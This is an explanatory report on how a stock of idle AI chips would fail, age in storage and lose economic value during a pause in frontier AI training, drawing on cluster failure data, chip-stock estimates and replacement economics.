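# Depreciation and Obsolescence of Idle AI Chips During Interruptions to AI Development

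## What is a compute overhang, and in what senses can it shrink?

A compute overhang is existing computing power that developers are not using to train the most advanced AI models but could switch to that purpose at short notice. The idea comes up mostly in arguments about pausing AI. If a treaty, a war or a financial crash stopped the training of new models for a few years, the world's data centers would still have their chips, and many people expect a sudden jump in the size of training runs once work resumed. How big a jump the old chips could support depends on how many break in the meantime and how far newer chips surpass those that still work.

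### Chips, training and inference

AI chips, also called AI accelerators, are processors for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. The main ones are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, a single chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and a frontier project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of chips. TSMC makes nearly all AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. It also joins each processor to its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory chips that come mostly from three other companies.

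Developers use these chips for training and inference. To train a model, thousands of chips work together for weeks, adjusting the model's internal numbers to fit a large body of data. Frontier training means training models that are among the largest or most capable of their time. Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. Running one copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it, but inference continues for as long as people use the model.

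Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. They measure the size of a training run in total FLOP, and lawmakers have begun to use that total to identify large runs. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of models whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. A hundred thousand H100s working at 40 percent of that speed would pass the EU's threshold in about three days.

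### What "overhang" means

"Overhang" has had more than one meaning. *Hardware overhang*, from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, uses it for a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when somebody writes the software for the first one, so that many could appear at once. The forum post *Taboo "compute overhang"* reports that friends gave different answers when asked what the term meant. Its best candidate for a definition is that an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. That is the meaning that matters for an interruption, and in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman suggested measuring it in orders of magnitude of training compute.

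The overhang can be written as log₁₀(C₁/C₀), where C₀ is the total FLOP of the largest training run before the interruption and C₁ is the total for the largest run a developer could start soon after the interruption ends. An overhang of one means that the developer could do a run ten times larger. C₁ is the product N × s × u × t, where N is the number of working chips the developer can gather, s is the peak speed of each chip, u is the fraction of that peak the run achieves, and t is the length of the run in seconds. If the other factors stay the same, losing half the chips lowers the overhang by only 0.3, and losing 90% of them lowers it by one.

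N is smaller than the world's stock of chips because no developer controls all of it. A large C₁ shows only what a developer could attempt, and researchers disagree about whether pauses lead to jumps at all.

### The size of the compute stock

The compute stock is all the AI chips that still work, whether running or switched off. Because chips differ so much in speed, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database measures them in H100-equivalents rather than counting them. It divides each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. One Google TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

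Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January 2026) put cumulative AI chip sales at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) gives a higher estimate of roughly 20 million sold by the end of 2025. (The number of physical chips was also about 20 million, but this is a coincidence, since many older chips count for a fraction of an H100 and the newest for more than two.) Because chips take time to install, not all of this compute was running at the end of 2025. The running total was about 16 million H100-equivalents if installation takes three months after the sale, or about 12 million if it takes six.

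Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. This is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. The total stock of computing power tripled in 2025, and a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts its growth at 2.6-fold a year. If that rate held through December, the stock would end 2026 near 50 million H100-equivalents. This is a rough extrapolation, but the figure of 20 million is certainly out of date, because Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

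These totals are very uncertain. In March 2026, for instance, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the number of Amazon Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, according to its *Changelog*. The database also uses speeds from specification sheets, which real workloads do not reach, and it does not subtract retired chips. Leaving retired chips in the count hardly matters while the stock is multiplying every year, because old chips are a small part of the total. It would matter a lot in an interruption that stopped new chips from arriving.

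Fast growth also keeps the stock of chips young. If the stock triples in a year, two thirds of its computing power is less than a year old. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* estimates that two of Nvidia's recent products, the GB200 and GB300, made up roughly 40 percent of the total at the end of 2025. An interruption that began now would therefore start with mostly new chips. If no more were added, the whole stock would then age by a year every year, which has not happened during the boom.

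### Four kinds of interruption

An interruption is a period in which frontier training, chip supply or both stop or fall sharply, whatever the cause. Its effect on the stock of chips depends on whether existing ones keep running and whether new ones keep arriving.

Most writing on overhang concerns a ban on large training runs during which factories keep making chips. Heninger (2023), in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, illustrates the worry with a worldwide ban that lasts five years and then ends completely. Hardware improves throughout, so the day after the ban ends, developers can train with far more computing power than anyone could use before it. Companies would switch off few chips during the ban. They would use them to answer requests, train models below the legal limit, or choose what people see in their social media feeds, which already takes a large share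 of Meta's chips.

The ban would probably displace only a minority of the work done on AI chips. The median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in use at the five leading developers at the end of 2025, a little under two fifths of the 16 million that were probably running worldwide. OpenAI used about half of its share for research and training and the rest for inference. If the other four did the same, frontier research and training occupied about a fifth of the world's running chips. The final training runs of large models took less, since most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments. Other users would likely have taken up the freed chips quickly in 2026, when supply was tight enough for hourly rents for AI chips to rise by about 30 percent, according to Epoch AI.

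So under this ban the stock of chips stays in use and keeps growing, though how fast is less clear. AI is one of the main markets for GPUs and the only market for TPUs, and Heninger argues that a ban would therefore slow improvement in the chips.

A stricter treaty could also stop chip production. The stock would then peak within months of the ban, once the chips already on their way had arrived, and after that it could only shrink. At the end of 2025, the gap between chips sold and chips running was about 4 million H100-equivalents, assuming the shorter of the two installation times. The treaty might let the chips keep running for inference, or it might require owners to shut them down and store them under seal. A few governments could carry out most of either version. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and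 about 10 percent in China.

A war or an earthquake in Taiwan would cut off new chips, but owners could still use the ones they had. The supply chain also depends on ASML in the Netherlands, the only company that makes the lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips, and on the three companies that make most of the HBM. Huawei's chips, about 6 percent of those sold in 2025, come through a separate manufacturing chain and might keep arriving. Owners would run their existing chips as hard as they could, and frontier training could continue on them. Little computing power would sit unused, so little overhang would build up. Training runs would no longer grow at their old pace, and when the factories reopened, new chips would arrive only as fast as they could be made, with no stockpile to release.

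Chips go idle when money or electricity runs out. In a financial crash, an owner who has lost customers may switch off or sell any chip whose rent no longer covers its running costs. Orders for new chips collapse, though deliveries can continue for a while because factories have work in progress. In a power shortage, demand remains intact, but chips sit in warehouses, as Epoch AI puts it, until somebody can plug them in. The total stock may keep growing while part of it sits unused. The chips in Epoch AI's January count would draw more than 10 gigawatts by themselves, and a data center needs roughly twice the rated power of its chips. Frontier training is still allowed during a crash or a shortage, so a developer with cash and a power contract could continue it and might buy other owners' chips cheaply.

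These cases can run into one another. A ban would frighten investors, for example, and might bring on a crash of its own.

### Five ways for a chip to lose value

The common claim that AI chips lose their value quickly can refer to at least five different events. An H100 that a cloud company bought in mid-2023 can serve as an example. Epoch AI estimates that H100s usually cost about $25,000 and that nearly 900,000 were sold that year.

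A chip may fail because a part inside it breaks and nobody can repair it. A single chip may lose all its computing power at once, or may not fail for many years. Across a fleet of thousands, these failures produce a small, steady loss called attrition.

A chip becomes obsolete when newer chips do the same work more cheaply, even if the chip itself hasn't changed. Nvidia began selling its Blackwell generation in late 2024, and by January 2026 the H100 brought in less than a tenth of the company's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. An H100 from 2023 still does as many operations per second as it did when it was installed, but at some point its owner could earn more by giving its space and power to a newer chip. Its economic life is then over, and it may go to a reseller or a scrapyard even though it still works perfectly.

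The market price to buy or rent a chip follows obsolescence only loosely, because it also depends on current demand. Rents rose in 2026 while better chips were arriving in record numbers. In a crash, prices could collapse even in a year when no new chips arrived.

Book value is the chip's value in the company's accounts. When the company buys the chip, its accountants choose a useful life, the number of years over which to spread the cost, and then subtract part of the $25,000 each year. If they spread it evenly, they subtract the same amount whether or not the chip is used. They can also change the schedule later, which alters the company's reported profit but doesn't affect the chip.

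Finally, the chip may no longer be suited to frontier training. This depends on how large the leading runs have become and whether the owner still has enough chips of the same kind on one fast network. Chips that are no longer used for frontier training can still be widely used for other work, a pattern Epoch AI observes across successive generations. For example, an H100 from 2023 could be used to answer user requests for years after the last frontier training run on H100s.

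An interruption delays some of these changes but not others. If the factories close, no newer chips appear and obsolescence nearly stops, but running chips keep failing and owners keep depreciating their chips on their books. If only large training runs stop, the leading runs stop growing, but better chips keep arriving, and the first developer to resume would want those. A market crash can wipe out a chip's price without changing its speed. In the overhang formula, only failure lowers N directly. A fall in price, book value or rank lowers N only if it leads an owner to scrap a working chip or break up its cluster.

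## How fast do AI chips fail, in use and switched off?

Most failures in an AI cluster do no lasting harm to a chip. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that monitoring software detected 38,236 explicit failures over three months in a training cluster of 9,600 GPUs run by ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. That is about four failures per GPU, yet the cluster spent 97 percent of its time on useful training.

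Failure counts for AI chips can include job interruptions, repairable faults and permanent losses, and much of the confusion about how long the chips last comes from treating them all as permanent. The GPUs in a training run work in step, so one software bug, loose cable or faulty GPU can stop all of them. This job interruption often ends within minutes, when the run restarts from its last saved state. A repairable fault keeps a server out of use until somebody resets it, reseats a card or replaces a broken part such as a power supply. A permanent loss is a GPU that nobody can return to service, and only these losses count as attrition.

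### What goes wrong

Engineers often describe failures over a machine's life with a "bathtub curve": the failure rate is high at first, while defective parts give out, then stays low for years, and rises again as the remaining parts wear out. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) reports the beginning and middle of this curve on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. While staff were still testing Delta and replacing bad hardware, a critical GPU error occurred somewhere in the machine about every nine minutes. Once it was in regular service, the average time between errors was 1.4 hours, and the error rate showed no clear trend over the next two and a half years.

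A few bad chips can produce most of the errors. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, counted more than 38,000 memory errors of one serious type, and a single GPU produced 99 percent of them.

Heat damages the joints between parts. A chip and its circuit board expand by different amounts as they warm up, so each cycle of heating and cooling strains the solder and the connectors. When a contact fails, the server can no longer reach the GPU, and the driver (the software that controls the chip) logs that the GPU has "fallen off the bus". Reseating the card may fix this, but a cracked joint inside the chip's package is much harder to repair.

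Memory errors are common but rarely lead to a GPU being replaced. GPUs correct a single wrong bit. If two bits in the same place go wrong, the job usually crashes, and at the next reset the GPU swaps the faulty row for a spare. The H100 has 512 spare rows, as many as its predecessor, the A100, although the H100s in Delta have 2.4 times as much memory. Delta's H100s averaged about one uncorrectable memory error per GPU every ten years, roughly three times the rate of its A100s. The recovery mechanisms limited the damage in 92 percent of cases. Of 24 such errors in 146 days, two led staff to replace a GPU.

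A GPU server's fans, cables, network cards, ordinary memory and power supplies can also fail. Such a failure takes up to eight working GPUs out of service, but only until the spare part arrives.

### From time between failures to a yearly rate

The mean time between failures (MTBF) is the total running time of all the machines divided by the number of failures. If 1,000 chips run for a year and ten fail, the MTBF is 100 years. This means that about one chip in 100 failed during the year. It does not show that a chip will last a century, because the chips ran for only a year.

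If the risk of failure is constant, the share of chips that fail within a year is 1 − e^(−1/M), where M is the mean time between failures (MTBF) in years. An MTBF of 100 years gives 1.0 percent a year, and one of nine years gives 10.5 percent. This is a rate of permanent failure only if the failures counted were permanent. It also does not measure wear-out if all the machines were young.

The average time between interruptions to a large training run is inversely proportional to the number of servers it uses. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) reports 6.5 failures per 1,000 server-days on one of Meta's clusters. At that rate, a job on 16,384 GPUs, which uses 2,048 servers, would have about 13 failures a day, or one every 1.8 hours, even though each server would go about five months between failures.

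### Meta's training clusters

The best-known failure data come from Meta's training of Llama 3, a large language model, on 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the run stopped 466 times over 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, mostly for maintenance, and the other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Meta attributed about 78 percent of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, including 58.7 percent to GPU problems. The cluster still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times.

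These numbers are often read to mean that 9 percent of GPUs fail each year. *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, an online analysis, shows most of the calculation. It divides the 148 interruptions that Meta attributed to faulty GPUs by the 16,384 GPUs in use and scales the result from 54 days to a year, which gives 6.1 percent. Adding about 72 interruptions from faulty GPU memory raises the figure to 9 percent.

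The arithmetic is correct, but it counts interruptions rather than failed chips. One faulty GPU can stop a run several times before anyone finds it, and a reset clears many memory errors. The same analysis gives a central estimate of 4 percent of GPUs failing per year, which assumes that about half of the GPU interruptions required a replacement. That share is inferred from indirect evidence, not from a count of GPUs that Meta removed.

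Later figures from Meta show that better operation can lower the interruption rate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day for a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs, while the rate for the Llama 3 run works out at 3.8. GPU memory was now the top cause, at 22.9 percent of interruptions, and faulty GPU computation had fallen from first to fourth, at 7.4 percent. Meta credits the change to fixes for specific faults and to "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". Part of the improvement may therefore have come from taking more GPUs out of the job, which the interruption rate does not measure. In one category, engineers traced 37 interruptions to seven servers.

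Kokolis and colleagues studied two older Meta clusters, with about 16,000 and 8,000 A100s, for 11 months, covering 4 million jobs and more than 150 million GPU-hours. They distinguish transient faults, such as a network link that briefly drops out, from permanent ones that require a repair or replacement. The larger cluster had 6.5 failures per 1,000 server-days and the smaller one 2.34. Staff also swapped GPUs about three times as often on the larger cluster, and the researchers suggest that its workloads may have strained the chips more. Because both clusters had the same basic design, this is some of the better evidence that hard use shortens a GPU's life, although the paper gives only the ratio, not the number of GPUs swapped.

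Failure rates on the larger cluster also rose and fell for reasons unrelated to wear, ranging from about 2.5 to 17.5 per 1,000 server-days. A driver bug caused many of the failures in late 2023, and a few servers with bad network links caused a spike in the summer of 2024. When engineers added an automatic health check, the recorded failure rate often went up because the check caught faults that had gone unnoticed.

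The researchers also looked for "lemon nodes", servers that kept causing failures but passed the usual checks. They found 40, which made up 1.2 percent of one cluster and 1.7 percent of the other. The root cause was a GPU in 28 percent of cases, ordinary memory modules in 21 percent, and connections, network cards, power supplies or other parts in the rest. Most of a lemon node is still usable once the bad part is found. Finding these servers helped cut the failure rate of large jobs from 14 percent to 4 percent.

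### How many chips do operators replace?

The data from Delta come closer to a rate of permanent failure, because Cui and colleagues report how many GPUs its staff replaced. Over 895 days, staff replaced four of 448 A100s, all because they would no longer boot. Over 146 days, they replaced two of 608 H100s because of memory errors that the chips could not repair. Dividing replacements by total running time gives 0.36 percent a year for the A100s and 0.82 percent for the H100s. The A100s had 14,821 critical errors over the 895 days, or about 3,700 for each chip replaced.

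These rates are very imprecise because they are based on only six chip failures. If the failures were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.1 to 0.9 percent a year for the A100s and 0.1 to 3 percent for the H100s, so the data do not establish that either model is more durable. The rates also exclude chips that staff replaced during initial testing. That is reasonable for chips already in service, but it understates failures in a new delivery. A replaced GPU is not always a permanent loss, since its maker or a repair shop may be able to fix it.

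The following table converts the various counts into events per 100 GPUs a year, assuming eight GPUs per server where the source counts servers.

| Machines | What the count includes | Events per 100 GPUs a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 9,600 GPUs | All explicit failures | About 1,600 | *The Ghost in the Datacenter* |
| Meta, 16,000 A100s | Failures of large jobs due to hardware or servers | 30 | Kokolis and colleagues |
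| Llama 3 run, 16,384 H100s | All unexpected interruptions | 17 | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| Meta, 8,000 A100s | Failures of large jobs due to hardware or servers | 11 | Kokolis and colleagues |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | All interruptions | 10 | *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* |
| Llama 3 run, 16,384 H100s | Interruptions from faulty GPUs and their memory | 9 | *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate* |
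| Delta, 608 H100s | GPUs replaced | 0.82 | Cui and colleagues |
| Delta, 448 A100s | GPUs replaced | 0.36 | Cui and colleagues |

Delta's chips are under less strain than those in a commercial training cluster. They are liquid-cooled, they average around 40°C, and the A100s and H100s were busy only 51 and 41 percent of the time. Tripling Delta's rates, to match the gap in GPU swaps between Meta's two clusters, would give about 1 to 2.5 percent a year. This adjustment is crude, but together with the online estimate of 4 percent, it suggests that a rate of 1 to 4 percent is plausible for chips in heavy use. The rate could rise as chips age, but none of these records follows modern chips for long enough to show whether it does.

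### Titan and Summit

The best evidence for older chips comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 Nvidia GPUs. According to Epoch AI, a study of six years of its records found a mean time between failures of only 2.9 years per GPU.

Many of the failures behind the 2.9-year figure probably did not kill a GPU, and Epoch AI also cautions that they were not necessarily catastrophic. If every failure had killed a GPU and the risk were constant, only 36 percent of the chips would have survived for three years. But in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke reads the survival curves from Titan as showing that more than 95 percent of the GPUs in the bottom section of each cabinet survived that long. For the average to be 36 percent, the sections above would have had to lose nearly all of theirs.

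Titan still lost far more GPUs than Delta has, and much of the difference comes from cooling. Cold air entered at the bottom of each cabinet and warmed as it rose. Even within the bottom section, more than 90 percent of the lowest GPUs were still working after six years, but only a little over 60 percent of the highest were. These figures correspond to constant failure rates of about 2 percent and 8 percent a year. Titan's hardware also had defects, and Oak Ridge had to rework its GPU assemblies and circuit boards during the machine's life. Titan's generation of GPUs also lacked spare memory rows, so an uncorrectable memory error disabled the whole GPU until a reset.

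Oak Ridge retired Titan while it still worked, because newer hardware was a better use of the laboratory's money. Titan's successor, Summit, ran more than 27,000 Nvidia V100s from 2018 to 2024, and Goedecke found no sign that Oak Ridge ever had to buy a second set. This rules out very short lives for the chips, but it is weak evidence for any particular failure rate, since the laboratory could have replaced thousands of GPUs without making news.

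### The claim that GPUs last one to three years

Many articles about AI's finances state that a GPU in a data center lasts one to three years. Goedecke traced the claim to an October 2024 social media post by Tech Fund, an anonymous investor. The post quotes an unnamed Google architect, who said of heavily used GPUs, "I think the lifespan will be three years at most." The quotation seems to come from an interview by Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders to answer investors' questions. Goedecke argues that people in such interviews have a reason to sound more certain than they are, and that an architect who knew Google's failure rate would probably have given it.

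The technology website Tom's Hardware reported on the post, and others repeated it. In *Lifespan of AI Chips*, a post on a Princeton research center's blog, Kshirsagar writes that technical analyses have "converged" on a lifespan of one to three years. However, his only source on physical wear is the same architect, who reportedly said that chips typically last one to two years at 60 to 70 percent utilization. The rest of his case is about obsolescence.

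There is good evidence that chips can last much longer. Google still runs seven- to eight-year-old TPUs at full utilization, according to a note by the research firm Alpine Macro cited in *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025). Goedecke notes that in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired an A100 server. Nvidia began making A100s in 2020. Neither statement gives a failure rate. Nobody outside Google knows how many TPUs of the same age have failed, and Amazon could keep a server in service for years while replacing GPUs inside it.

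Still, the three-year limit is hard to reconcile with any of the measurements. Even at the inflated failure rate of 9 percent a year, three quarters of the chips would still work after three years. The architect might be right about some clusters that are badly cooled or used unusually heavily, but no published data support three years as a general lifespan.

### Epoch AI's assumed lifespan

In early 2025, Epoch AI estimated the computing power of all Nvidia data center GPUs still in service, assuming that GPU lifespans follow a normal distribution with a mean of five years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years. Five years is roughly the geometric mean of two figures for mean time between failures, 2.9 years for Titan and about nine years for the Llama 3 training run. The standard deviation comes from AI Impacts.

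For the Llama 3 figure, Epoch AI divided the cluster's total running time by 268 GPU-related failures. Meta's reported GPU share of failures, 58.7 percent, implies about 246, which would raise the mean time between failures to nearly ten years. Epoch AI calls both of its figures lower bounds because not all the failures were fatal. Five years comes from the midpoint of these lower bounds, so it is probably too short as an estimate of a chip's purely physical lifespan.

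Changing the assumed mean lifespan of chips from three to nine years made little difference to Epoch AI's result. Nvidia's installed computing power still grew 2.3-fold a year, and the total rose only from 3 × 10²¹ to 4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. The assumed lifespan would matter far more if new chips stopped arriving. Under Epoch AI's assumption, 9 percent of a batch of chips has failed by age three, half by age five and 91 percent by age seven. By comparison, a constant loss of 2 percent a year would remove only 13 percent in seven years.

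### What happens to hardware that is switched off

All these rates come from machines in use. None of the studies followed an AI cluster through years of storage and a restart, so they don't show how often hardware fails in storage. A rough estimate has to start from how the individual parts age.

The wear from running a chip stops when the power is off. Current no longer pushes metal atoms along the chip's tiny wires, a process called electromigration that can eventually break a connection, and voltage no longer ages the transistors. The chip stays near room temperature instead of heating and cooling with each job, and the fans and pumps don't run. Using a chip less may also help. When Delta's H100s were new and many sat idle, they had far fewer errors than its older GPUs, which Cui and colleagues attribute to low utilization in their earlier paper. But those chips were powered on and newly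 installed, so their error rates are only a partial guide to storage.

Other kinds of aging continue while the equipment is switched off. Moisture and sulfur in the air corrode metal contacts, and a data center without climate control can become damp enough for water to condense on cold equipment. Some power supplies contain electrolytic capacitors, which hold a liquid that slowly dries out. The insulating film inside them also deteriorates without voltage, so manufacturers often advise raising the voltage gradually after a few years in storage. Grease in fan bearings hardens, and the small battery that maintains a server's clock and settings runs down. The large batteries for backup power can be ruined if nobody recharges them.

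Most of the newest AI servers need liquid cooling. The coolant contains chemicals that prevent corrosion and bacterial growth, but these lose their effect over time. If the coolant sits still for years, deposits could block the narrow channels in the metal plates that cool the chips. An owner would have to drain and dry the cooling loops or keep circulating and testing the coolant.

Manufacturers publish temperature and humidity limits for storing their equipment, but these are meant for shipping and warehousing, and meeting them does not guarantee that a server will start after five years. The industry body JEDEC requires only that a data center solid-state drive at the end of its rated life hold its data for three months without power at 40°C. Data lasts considerably longer in a cooler room or on a less worn drive. Losing it would not damage the GPUs, but anyone mothballing a cluster should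 still copy trained models and other important files to another medium.

Bare chips seem to store well. Some distributors keep discontinued chips in dry, sealed packaging for a decade or more and sell them as working parts. An AI accelerator is more complicated, with memory stacks, thousands of fine solder joints and a large circuit board, but the main threats to it in storage are moisture, dirt and careless handling. In a clean, dry and cool room, GPUs would probably fail more slowly than in use. The cooling system, batteries and power equipment are likely to cause more trouble than the GPUs. In a humid building with nobody in charge, losses could be far higher.

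### Restarting a stored cluster

Some damage would appear only when the power came back on. All four A100s that Delta's staff replaced had failed to boot, a fault that can stay hidden until someone tries to start the machine. Warming up also strains joints already weakened by heat cycles or corrosion. But shutting down and restarting once adds only one deep heat cycle, which is little compared with years of starting and stopping jobs. Moving the servers to a warehouse and back, and recabling them, could do more harm than the storage.

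Engineers would have to test the cluster much as if it were new. When Meta first brought up the larger of its two A100 clusters, bad links cut the network's bandwidth by 50 to 75 percent. A stored cluster could have a similar problem even if all its GPUs worked. Training would then run slowly or not at all until technicians cleaned or replaced the faulty connections. Engineers would also want to power up the servers in stages. The Llama 3 paper reports that when tens of thousands of GPUs start or stop work together, a data center's power use can suddenly change by tens of megawatts.

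Clusters need a moderate supply of spare parts. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training an open-source language model on 60 GPU servers, with four more in reserve and hardware problems almost every week. In a simulation based on Delta's data, a month-long job on all 608 H100s needed 5 percent more GPUs to run almost without a break, or 2 percent more if staff could bring a failed server back within five minutes. After an interruption, an owner who could not buy new parts could take them from other servers in the same cluster, leaving it slightly smaller. Repair shops, such as those in China that fix Nvidia chips, could save some of the broken boards.

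Kokolis and colleagues point out that in newer systems such as Nvidia's GB200, the unit of repair is a whole rack instead of a single server. A GB200 rack contains 72 GPUs joined by one fast internal network, so a leak or a fault in the shared equipment can put many working chips out of use at once.

Skilled staff may be scarcer than parts. Meta's engineers took several hours to several days per investigation to trace the 37 interruptions to seven servers, even though they had been working on the cluster continuously. An owner who laid off such a team during a long pause would have to train a new one. Even a switched-off site needs a few people to control humidity, maintain the coolant and batteries, and guard equipment worth billions of dollars. Starting a sample of servers every few months would reveal problems early, though a treaty that kept the chips under seal might forbid it.

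### When software support ends

A working GPU also needs a driver, firmware (basic software stored on the hardware) and libraries that let programs use it. Updates to this software can greatly affect reliability. A faulty software change caused some of the failures on Meta's A100 clusters, and a new driver fixed it. Cui and colleagues partly credit driver upgrades for the H100's better record on Delta. If the supplier stopped maintaining this software, the chips would not break, but bugs that stop jobs would remain.

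Nvidia usually supports its data center chips for longer than the interruptions most people have in mind. CUDA 13, a 2025 release of its main programming software, dropped support for the V100, which came out in 2017. If Nvidia also supports the H100 for about eight years, that support will end around 2030. Chips that lose support stop getting updates but can still run, as V100s do with older versions of CUDA.

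A cluster stored with a complete copy of its software could therefore run its old training code on the day it restarted. Newer code might need changes to run, and a machine without security updates would be risky to connect to the internet or rent to strangers. Owners would also have to keep any license keys, passwords and certificates that the system checks when it starts, and some of these may have expired.

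## Why does a working chip lose value, and how fast have prices fallen?

A working AI chip can earn less than half as much in its third year as in its first because customers pay less for each hour of its use. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, estimates that an H100 from the second half of 2023 earned about $32,500 after running costs in its first year and $14,700 in its third.

### How newer chips lower the rent on old ones

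Epoch AI estimates that the computing performance of AI chips per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. This is an average over all the chips sold, which differ a lot. In the last quarter of 2025, a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB200 bought 1.76 times as much performance as one spent on an H100, according to Epoch AI. The ratio was 2.33 for the newer GB300, 4.38 for Amazon's Trainium2 and 5.88 for Google's TPU v6e. Amazon and Google design their own chips and so avoid Nvidia's profit margin. Energy efficiency has improved a little more slowly. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years for the best chips.

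Suppose a cloud company installs chips that do twice as much work per dollar. It can charge less for each unit of computation than the owners of older chips and still recover its costs. Customers who can move will do so, or will threaten to move to get a discount. The owner of an H100 then has to lower the rent until the work costs about the same on either chip. The H100 still uses as much electricity as before, so the owner's profit margin shrinks.

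### When to switch a chip off and when to replace it

An owner should switch a chip off when R < c, where R is the chip's hourly revenue and c is the hourly running cost that switching it off would save. The purchase price does not matter, because switching the chip off will not recover it. *Depreciation* (2025), a post on DSHR's Blog, takes this test from Bitcoin mining, where a machine becomes obsolete once the coins it earns no longer pay for its electricity.

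A chip can pass this test and still occupy space and power that a better chip could use. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, a December 2025 post in which Kshirsagar returns to the subject of chip lifespans, describes this choice for a data center that cannot get more electricity. The owner should replace the old chip when

(Rₙ − cₙ − kₙ) / wₙ > (Rₒ − cₒ) / wₒ

where n marks the new chip and o the old one, w is the power each takes from the site, and k is the new chip's purchase cost per hour of use. The old chip has no k because the owner has already paid for it. If somebody will buy the old chip, its resale price reduces the cost of the new one.

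A new chip has to earn much of its cost early, because better chips will soon compete with it. Geske, Ramey and Shapiro (2004), in *Why Do Computers Depreciate?*, use a standard formula for the yearly cost of owning a machine, P(r + δ − π), where P is the machine's price, r is the interest rate, δ is its depreciation rate, and π is the yearly change in the price of new machines of the same quality. Epoch AI's figure of a 49 percent yearly improvement in computation per dollar means that the price of a given amount of computation falls by 33 percent a year. If interest is 10 percent and 2 percent of chips fail each year, a new chip must earn about 45 percent of its price in the first year, on top of its running costs.

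A site with 14 megawatts of power, for example, can run 10,000 H100s at 700 watts each if the building needs twice the rated power of its chips. Zeoli puts the full cost of a 2023 H100 at $40,000, including its share of the server, network and storage. He assumes a running cost of $0.40 an hour and 6,132 rented hours a year, or 70 percent of the time. At Epoch AI's rates of improvement, new chips three years later do 2.7 times as much work per watt and 3.3 times as much per dollar. The same site could then power the equivalent of 27,400 H100s for about $332 million, compared with $400 million for the original chips.

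The site's running costs stay the same because its power use does. To cover their purchase cost, the new chips have to earn a further $149 million a year, or $0.89 for each H100-equivalent hour they sell. If that hour rents for $2.75, the old chips make $144 million a year after running costs, while the new ones make $289 million after running and purchase costs, so the owner should replace the old chips. If the hour rents for $1, the old chips make $37 million and the new ones would lose nearly $6 million. Old and new chips make the same amount at a rent of $1.40. The table repeats the calculation for other ages.

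| Age of the old chips | Work new chips can do on the same power | Rent per H100-equivalent hour above which replacement pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4 times | $6.90 |
| 2 years | 2.0 times | $2.70 |
| 3 years | 2.7 times | $1.40 |
| 4 years | 3.8 times | $0.81 |
| 5 years | 5.4 times | $0.49 |

Rents stay above these thresholds only if something limits the supply of new computation. If anyone could buy new chips and plug them in, competition would push the rent down to the full cost of an hour on a new chip. A new chip would earn nothing beyond that cost, so owners would have no reason to replace an old one until it failed the switch-off test, which would take about five and a half years in this example.

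Cloud companies have kept some chips for longer. Ornn, which publishes an index of GPU rents, reports in *On GPU Depreciation* that Microsoft's cloud business retired its K80, P100 and P40 GPUs seven to nine years after their launch. Google's cloud business shut down its last P100s in September 2026. Zeoli notes that none of these chips were retired because they had stopped working.

### Obsolescence needs successors

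The best measurements of how newer machines lower the value of old ones come from personal computers. Geske and colleagues collected 3,112 prices of used Compaq and Gateway PCs between 1990 and 2001, covering 1,170 models, from a guide that surveyed dealers about sale prices. They compared each with the price of the same model when new. They also estimated that the price of new computers, adjusted for processor speed, memory, disk size and other features, fell by 32 percent a year, almost the same as the fall implied by Epoch AI's figure for AI chips.

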